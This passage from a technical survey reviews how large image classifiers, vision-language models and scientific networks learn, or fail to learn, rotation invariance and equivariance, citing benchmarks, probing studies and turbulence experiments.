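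Researchers could use the difference between the clock and the pizza to test language models. Suppose a model stored the starting day and the number of days to add as points on one circle of period 7, then averaged the two points. The score of the correct answer would be 22% as large when the points were three steps apart as when they coincided. A model that used the clock would not show this drop.

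## The same tests on large pretrained models

The circles that language models use for weekdays come from text. Researchers can test rotation more directly in models trained on photographs, because they can turn any photograph by a known angle. The main difference from the digit experiments is that these models learned from very large collections of photographs, most of them upright and none rotated on purpose.

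### Surveys of ImageNet classifiers

In 2022, Gruver and colleagues applied their Lie-derivative measure to 410 pretrained classifiers. It measures how quickly a classifier's outputs change as the image begins to rotate, shift or shear. The classifiers included convolutional networks, vision transformers and Mixers, which pass information between image patches with small perceptrons instead of attention. The outputs of more accurate classifiers changed more slowly under all three transformations. At equal accuracy, transformers were about as invariant to shifts as convolutional networks, although only convolution has shift equivariance built in.

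They also traced the error to individual layers. In convolutional networks, much of it came from shrinking the feature maps and from the activation functions. In transformers, the first step, which cuts the image into patches, contributed the most. In a ResNet-50, each layer's share of the error was nearly the same for rotations as for shifts, which suggests that aliasing caused both.

LieGG found that small digit classifiers were more invariant to rotation when they had more parameters. In their survey, Gruver and colleagues found the same trend for shifts within families of large models. More training data and better training methods also helped, and each of these three factors mattered more than an architectural change designed to reduce aliasing.

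Moskalev and colleagues found that a perceptron trained with augmentation lost its invariance as images of digits were blended with images of clothing. The large classifiers were also less equivariant on test photographs than on training photographs, and the gap widened on images of tissue and the retina. Convolutional networks and transformers had similar gaps. These results confirm the small experiment's finding for models trained on far more varied data.

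Gruver and colleagues further trained a large pretrained transformer on rotated MNIST. It mislabeled 1.14% of the test digits, while networks with built-in rotation symmetry had errors between 0.68% and 2.28%. Training on rotated digits can make a large transformer about as accurate as one with built-in rotation symmetry, but the training and test digits came from the same range of angles, so this experiment does not test the missing-pose result.

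Since the Lie derivative says little about large turns, *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* measures quarter turns instead, in the layers before the output. Each layer consists of channels, and each channel is a map of where one feature occurs in the image. The score for channel c is

max corr(f_c(gx), g f_c′(x)),

where the maximum is over all channels c′. If channel 3 detects horizontal edges and channel 8 detects vertical ones, the map in channel 3 after a quarter turn should match a turned copy of the earlier map in channel 8. Requiring c′ = c gives the corresponding score for invariance.

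The study used this measure on small and large networks. The small ones had seven layers and were trained to classify MNIST digits other than 0, 1, 6 and 8. One version was trained only on upright digits, another on digits in all four poses, and a third on all four poses with the added task of predicting the pose. Their scores hardly differed before the last layers, so rotated training images had little effect on the early layers. In all three versions, the early layers were much more equivariant than invariant, meaning they held rotated versions of a feature in separate channels.

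Six ImageNet classifiers had the same pattern in their early layers. This agrees with the rotated families that Olah and colleagues found by hand in InceptionV1. The size of the scores is harder to interpret, because the best match among hundreds of channels will be fairly good even by chance. Running the same test on an untrained network of the same width would measure that chance level.

In these six models, the rotation scores before the final pooling step had little relation to accuracy. This doesn't necessarily contradict the survey of 410 classifiers, in which Gruver and colleagues measured how much the output changes under a slight tilt. A good classifier should ignore a slight tilt, but it can do well on ImageNet without handling quarter turns, which are rare in photographs. Six models are also very few for estimating a correlation.

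The models with the lowest rotation scores in their earlier layers had the highest scores just before the output. As with LieGG's seven-layer perceptron, a measurement at the output is a poor guide to the layers before it.

### When some orientations are more common

Datasets of rotated digits usually cover all angles evenly, so p(gx) = p(x) for every rotation g, where p(x) is the probability of image x in the dataset. Natural data rarely meet this condition, and *To Augment or Not to Augment?* calls the violation distributional symmetry breaking. A baseball may appear in a photograph at any angle, but a coffee mug usually stands upright. The labels can still be invariant to rotation, since a mug lying on its side is still a mug.

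The paper measures this unevenness without any knowledge of how the data were made. The procedure splits a dataset in two, rotates every example in one half at random, and trains a small network to tell the halves apart. If all orientations are equally common, no network can do better than 50% on new examples. If θᵢ is the share of the data in pose i and the group has N rotations, the best possible accuracy for one object and its rotated copies is

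1 − ½ Σᵢ min(1/N, θᵢ).

For quarter turns, the best accuracy on a dataset with only upright images is 87.5% rather than 100%, because a quarter of the random turns are by zero degrees and leave the image unchanged. If 70% of the images were upright and 10% were in each of the other poses, the best accuracy would be 72.5%.

| Data | Rotations | Accuracy at telling original from rotated |
|---|---|---|
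| MNIST digits | Quarter turns | 86.9% |
| ModelNet40 objects | All rotations in space | 93.9% |
| QM7b molecules | All rotations in space | 89.7% |
| QM9 molecules | All rotations in space | 98.3% |

MNIST is almost as uneven as possible. The result for molecules is more surprising because a molecule has no natural upright position. The software that produced the QM9 structures seems to have placed them in preferred orientations.

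With data this uneven, the theorems about ensembles don't apply, so they don't predict whether a model trained on upright photographs will be equivariant.

Orientation can also carry information about the label, as with 6 and 9. When the researchers predicted ModelNet40 labels from the objects' orientation alone, accuracy was 12.5%, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. A network that ignores orientation cannot use this clue. On upright MNIST digits, a network trained without augmentation was 98.8% accurate and one trained with it was 97.6% accurate. On rotated digits, the network trained without augmentation was only 40.7% accurate.

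Augmentation can increase the error even when the correct answer never depends on orientation. The researchers proved, in a simplified regression model, that this can happen if a feature that changes under rotation is strongly correlated with one that doesn't. The first feature can stand in for the second until augmentation makes it useless. A large model's lack of invariance may therefore be a reasonable response to its data, whereas in a classifier trained on evenly rotated digits it is an error.

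Small parts of an object are less uneven in orientation than the whole. The test's accuracy was 55.6% on groups of ten neighbouring points cut from each ModelNet40 object and 96.6% on the full 1,024 points. If the same is true of photographs, they contain edges and curves at nearly every angle even though the scenes are upright. This would explain why the early layers of ImageNet classifiers contain rotated copies of features while the whole network is not invariant to large rotations.

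### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

Perin and Deny, who had left one pose of one digit out of training, also worked on a related experiment with large models, *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024). The team rendered 51 kinds of object without a background, both upright and rotated in three dimensions. People and neural networks then chose between two names for each image, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

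Five image classifiers trained on very large datasets made almost no mistakes on upright objects. On turned objects, the best classifier was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 98.9% for people with no time limit. When people saw the image for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy fell to near that of the networks, although people and networks made different mistakes.

The networks look somewhat worse on these images than they would on random poses, because the researchers used another network, EfficientNet, to pick the poses, and it had misclassified 45 of the 96 turned images. The best of the five classifiers reached 82% accuracy on the other 51 images and less than 60% on those 45. Even 82% is well below the accuracy on upright objects.

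The result for these classifiers is consistent with the missing-pose experiment. They recognised an object in common poses but often failed in a rare one, even though their training images showed many other objects from many sides. This was not a controlled repetition of that experiment, because nobody had removed particular poses from the training images. Turning the objects also hid some sides and exposed others, which rotation in the image plane never does.

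Among the vision-language models, which take both images and text, the versions of GPT-4 and Claude tested also did much worse on rotated objects, but Gemini 1.5 Flash was right 97.7% of the time, close to the human score. Large networks therefore don't always fail on unusual poses. The experiment can't show whether Gemini learned a general rule about rotation or, like Perin and Deny's digit networks, had seen enough unusual angles to interpolate.

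### Sideways photographs

A model can recognise a rotated object without being able to report the rotation. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models can report it, using 350 photographs of people, daily life and landscapes. The models were shown each photograph turned counterclockwise by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and asked to pick the angle. On a subset of 50 photographs, three people averaged above 97% accuracy at every angle.

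We can tell how far a photograph has been turned only because photographs have a usual orientation. If the originals were evenly distributed over the four poses, the picture alone would not be enough to tell.

| Model | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99% | 51% | 5% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 69% | 93% | 19% |

Every model recognised upright photographs, and the stronger ones usually recognised upside-down ones. No model, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could reliably tell a 90-degree rotation from a 270-degree one. If a model recognised every sideways photograph but guessed the direction, its accuracies at 90 and 270 degrees would add up to 100%, even if it favoured one direction. GPT-4o's add up to 88%, which is close to this pattern.

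Further training supports the same interpretation. After Niu and colleagues trained a model on other rotated images, it became much better at recognising upside-down photographs. But when it improved at either 90 or 270 degrees, it got worse at the other, as one would expect if training only changed which of the two angles it guessed.

Mirror images may be part of the reason, although the benchmark doesn't test this. Let m mirror an image from left to right and let r turn it by 90 degrees. Then

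m r x = r⁻¹ m x,

so mirroring a photograph turned by 90 degrees gives its mirror image turned by 270. If a network's features are invariant to mirroring, these two pictures have the same features. The mirror image of an ordinary photograph usually looks just as natural as the original, so the network can't know which angle is correct. Upside-down photographs don't cause this problem, because mirroring leaves them upside down. Many image models train on mirrored copies, and Lenc and Vedaldi found that AlexNet was nearly invariant to mirroring. To test the explanation, one could check whether a model gives the same answer for a photograph at 90 degrees and its mirror image at 270.

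In Amin's small digit classifiers, the average activations for opposite poses were hard to tell apart. The same was true of the two sideways poses in the large models, but the stronger models easily separated upright from upside-down photographs. Photographs contain skies, floors and standing people, which show which way is up much more clearly than the strokes of a digit do.

The models failed even though the pixels contain information about the angle. Woehrer's fully trained estimators could find a photograph's angle to within a few degrees, although some relied partly on JPEG traces. Niu and colleagues improved the weaker models' answers without changing the models. They turned the input through four further angles, asked about each version, subtracted the added angle from each answer and took a majority vote. This imposes the rule that each extra quarter turn of the picture should add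 90 degrees to the answer. The method needs several calls to the model and works only when the possible angles are known.

*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) introduces a harder task, in which a model gets only the original image and must predict what someone would see or read after a half turn. One part of the benchmark has 68 pairs of images whose interpretation can change when they are upside down. Because the model must apply the rotation itself, this task comes closer to testing for a rule about how representations change than asking the model to name the angle of a visible image does.

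### Pose in the middle layers

A vision-language model's answers don't show where in the model information about an angle is lost. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2025) examines every layer of four families of vision transformers. The family called ViT here was trained to classify labelled images, CLIP was trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone.

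The task came from a classic psychology experiment. Each example contains two pictures, and the second shows a rotated view of either the same object or its mirror image. The seven datasets, with 20,000 pairs each, cover block figures, strings of characters and tables with fruit. The researchers kept the transformer frozen, averaged a layer's activations over the image patches, and trained a small network to tell the two cases apart.

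In most models, the middle layers did better than the last ones. The ViT models trained on labels did worse than the other families, perhaps because learning to name objects favors features that ignore pose. On the hardest block figures, which could turn freely, only the largest DINOv3 had any success, and only around its 18th layer. These results fit the earlier suggestion that a network can keep the angle in an early layer and discard it in a late one. Probing only the final features of these models would often have missed information that was present earlier.

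Mason and colleagues also turned one block figure through a full circle and plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. In layer 16 of the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, the points formed a smooth ring ordered by angle, like the rings in small autoencoders. They formed no such ring in layer 3, so the ring was not yet the most prominent feature there. But the turning figure produces a closed loop of images, so the activations in layer 3 must also contain a closed loop, even if the plot doesn't show it.

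The picture doesn't show that the ring follows a matrix rule. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth had already checked three pretrained models and ruled out a length-preserving matrix rule for the models' final features. Mason and colleagues also didn't change the activations, so whether later layers use the ring remains untested.

Another large model, a masked autoencoder trained to fill in missing patches of an image, failed the mental rotation task at every layer. This seems to contradict the results from Kalinin's small autoencoders, which stored orientation because rebuilding the digit required it. However, a digit autoencoder has to compress the whole image into a few numbers, while a masked autoencoder keeps separate activations for each patch. Averaging over the patches may remove the arrangement that contains the pose. Gruver and colleagues successfully trained a masked autoencoder on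 rotated MNIST, where it only had to classify the digit.

### Readable angles and wrong answers

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, compared the answers of vision-language models with what a probe can read from the models. Their benchmark uses photographs of 73 products on a turntable, taken every 5 degrees. Each product turns about its vertical axis, so different sides come into view. The models receive two photographs and answer questions about the rotation between them.

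| Question | Chance | Average of 12 models | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 50% | 87.8% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Is the turn small, medium or large? | 33.3% | 40.5% | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| Which of nine angles is it? | 11.1% | 21.7% | 34.6% | 56.5% |

High scores on the first question are not evidence that a model represents rotation. When the object has not turned, the two photographs are the same file, so a model can answer correctly just by detecting whether the photographs differ at all.

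On the third question, the models' answers cluster at 0, 90 and 180 degrees. All nine angles occur equally often, so these three should make up a third of the answers. They made up between 91.8% and 99.6% in three open models that Wang and colleagues examined closely, and 68.9% in GPT-5.4. The clustering persisted in the open models when the researchers removed the images, so it comes largely from what the models predict from the text alone. Rounding to the nearest of the three angles doesn't explain it, because the models often answered 90 when the correct angle was 30 or 150, which would round to 0 and 180.

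Wang and colleagues then trained linear probes on the frozen activations of the three open models and tested each probe on products that were not in its training data. In the vision encoder, which processes each photograph separately, the probe's input was the absolute difference between the two photographs' activations. In the language model, the input was the final activations, from which the model produces its answer. The table gives the range of scores across models, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

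| Question | Probe on the vision encoder | Probe just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 98.0–98.6 | 100 |
| Small, medium or large? | 28.0–30.2 | 15.4–31.5 |
| Which of nine angles? | 15.0–20.1 | 13.0–15.7 |

A score of 30 on the second question corresponds to an accuracy of about 53%, so the coarse angle is only partly readable. But the probe just before the answer still scored 17 to 19 points higher than the model itself. On the exact angle, its lead was at most 1.4 points. The models seem to contain little information about exact angles and to fail to use some of the information they have about coarse ones.

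As a control, Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training examples. The scores for the coarse angle in one encoder layer fell from between 28 and 39 to slightly below zero, so the probe had not succeeded by chance or by fitting noise. This control can't show that the model learned anything about rotation, because a larger turn often changes more of the picture, which a probe could detect from raw pixels. Running the same probe on the pixels and on an untrained encoder would help show whether the original scores depended on what the model had learned.

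The comparison also favours the probe, because it trained on examples with correct answers while the model received none. From those examples, a probe can learn where "medium" ends and "large" begins. To make the test stricter, the researchers trained new probes on a different collection of objects. The probes' lead on the coarse angle was then 11.1, 3.7 and 22.8 points for the three models. With only 243 test pairs, the 3.7-point lead could easily be sampling error, but the other two are less likely to be.

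Another experiment added a small decoder that reads the rotation from an early layer of the encoder and describes it to the model in words, such as that the rotation is large. Accuracy on the coarse angle rose by 22 to 28 points, which is unsurprising because the added text nearly gives the answer. The gains of 6 to 12 points in choosing an exact angle are more informative, since the text gave only a range. Giving the model the text from a different example slightly lowered its average score across the benchmark, so the content of the text mattered.

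This experiment shows that the models can use an angle once they receive it as text. It doesn't show which internal activations they normally use, because the decoder bypasses the usual path from image to answer. To test that, researchers could shift the activations along the direction that a probe reads and check whether the answer moves from "small" to "large".

Large models, like small networks, may therefore not use an angle that can be read from them. The classifier in the small example didn't need the angle, but these models need it to answer the question and still leave some of it unused. Their scores may soon be out of date, since GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, already gave less crowded answers than GPT-4o (82.0%), and later models may do better.

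### Symmetry learned from physical data

In physics and chemistry, the symmetry is often exact even when some orientations are more common than others in the data. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* found that augmentation on the molecules in QM9 usually helped or did little harm, even on test molecules in their original orientations. On MNIST and ModelNet40, it reduced accuracy on the original test data. The results may differ partly because a molecule's orientation in QM9 revealed almost nothing about the properties the network had to predict. So the advice that follows from small rotated datasets, to augment whenever the labels are invariant, holds for some natural datasets but not others.

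AlphaFold 3, a 2024 model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, relies on randomly rotated training examples to handle rotation. Its predecessor had rotation symmetry built into the part that places the atoms. AlphaFold 3's success shows that a large scientific model can work well without built-in symmetry, but its accuracy alone doesn't show how closely its predictions rotate with the input.

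McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026), in *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*, measured this directly for a different task. They trained convolutional networks to reconstruct a detailed turbulent flow from a coarse version. The laws of fluid motion have no preferred direction, so rotating the coarse flow should rotate the reconstruction in the same way. They used the 24 rotations that map a cube onto itself, which need no interpolation because they only rearrange the grid points.

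Without augmentation, the equivariance error fell as the number of training samples grew. McConkey and colleagues call this implicit augmentation, because the flow already contains similar swirls at many angles. The error fell faster for flow in the middle of a channel than near a wall, where the swirls have more strongly preferred directions. The table compares networks trained on 1,500 samples.

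| Training region | Network | Equivariance error | Loss in the same region | Loss in the other region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Ordinary | 0.0034 | 0.0019 | 0.0061 |
| Middle | Augmented | 0.0020 | 0.0017 | 0.0056 |
| Middle | Built-in symmetry | 0.000015 | 0.0016 | 0.0055 |
| Near the wall | Ordinary | 0.017 | 0.0057 | 0.0021 |
| Near the wall | Augmented | 0.0055 | 0.0057 | 0.0019 |
| Near the wall | Built-in symmetry | 0.000051 | 0.0055 | 0.0018 |

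The networks with lower equivariance error also did better on the other region, but the benefit was much smaller than the drop in equivariance error. Near the wall, augmentation reduced the equivariance error by two thirds but did not change the loss there. Networks with built-in symmetry had the lowest loss in every case, with about a seventh as many parameters.

Part of the fall in equivariance error follows from better accuracy. If U is the correct detailed flow for a coarse flow x, then

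‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(gx) − gU‖ + ‖U − f(x)‖.

A network that is accurate on both the original and the rotated flow must therefore be nearly equivariant. The network learned from the data to be accurate in orientations that the training flow only partly covered.

This agrees with Perin and Deny's finding that more training angles help, and extends it to natural data, to which nobody added rotated copies. It is weaker evidence about large pretrained models, because the ordinary network had 1.8 million parameters and learned a single task from scratch. The experiment did not test the effect of scale.
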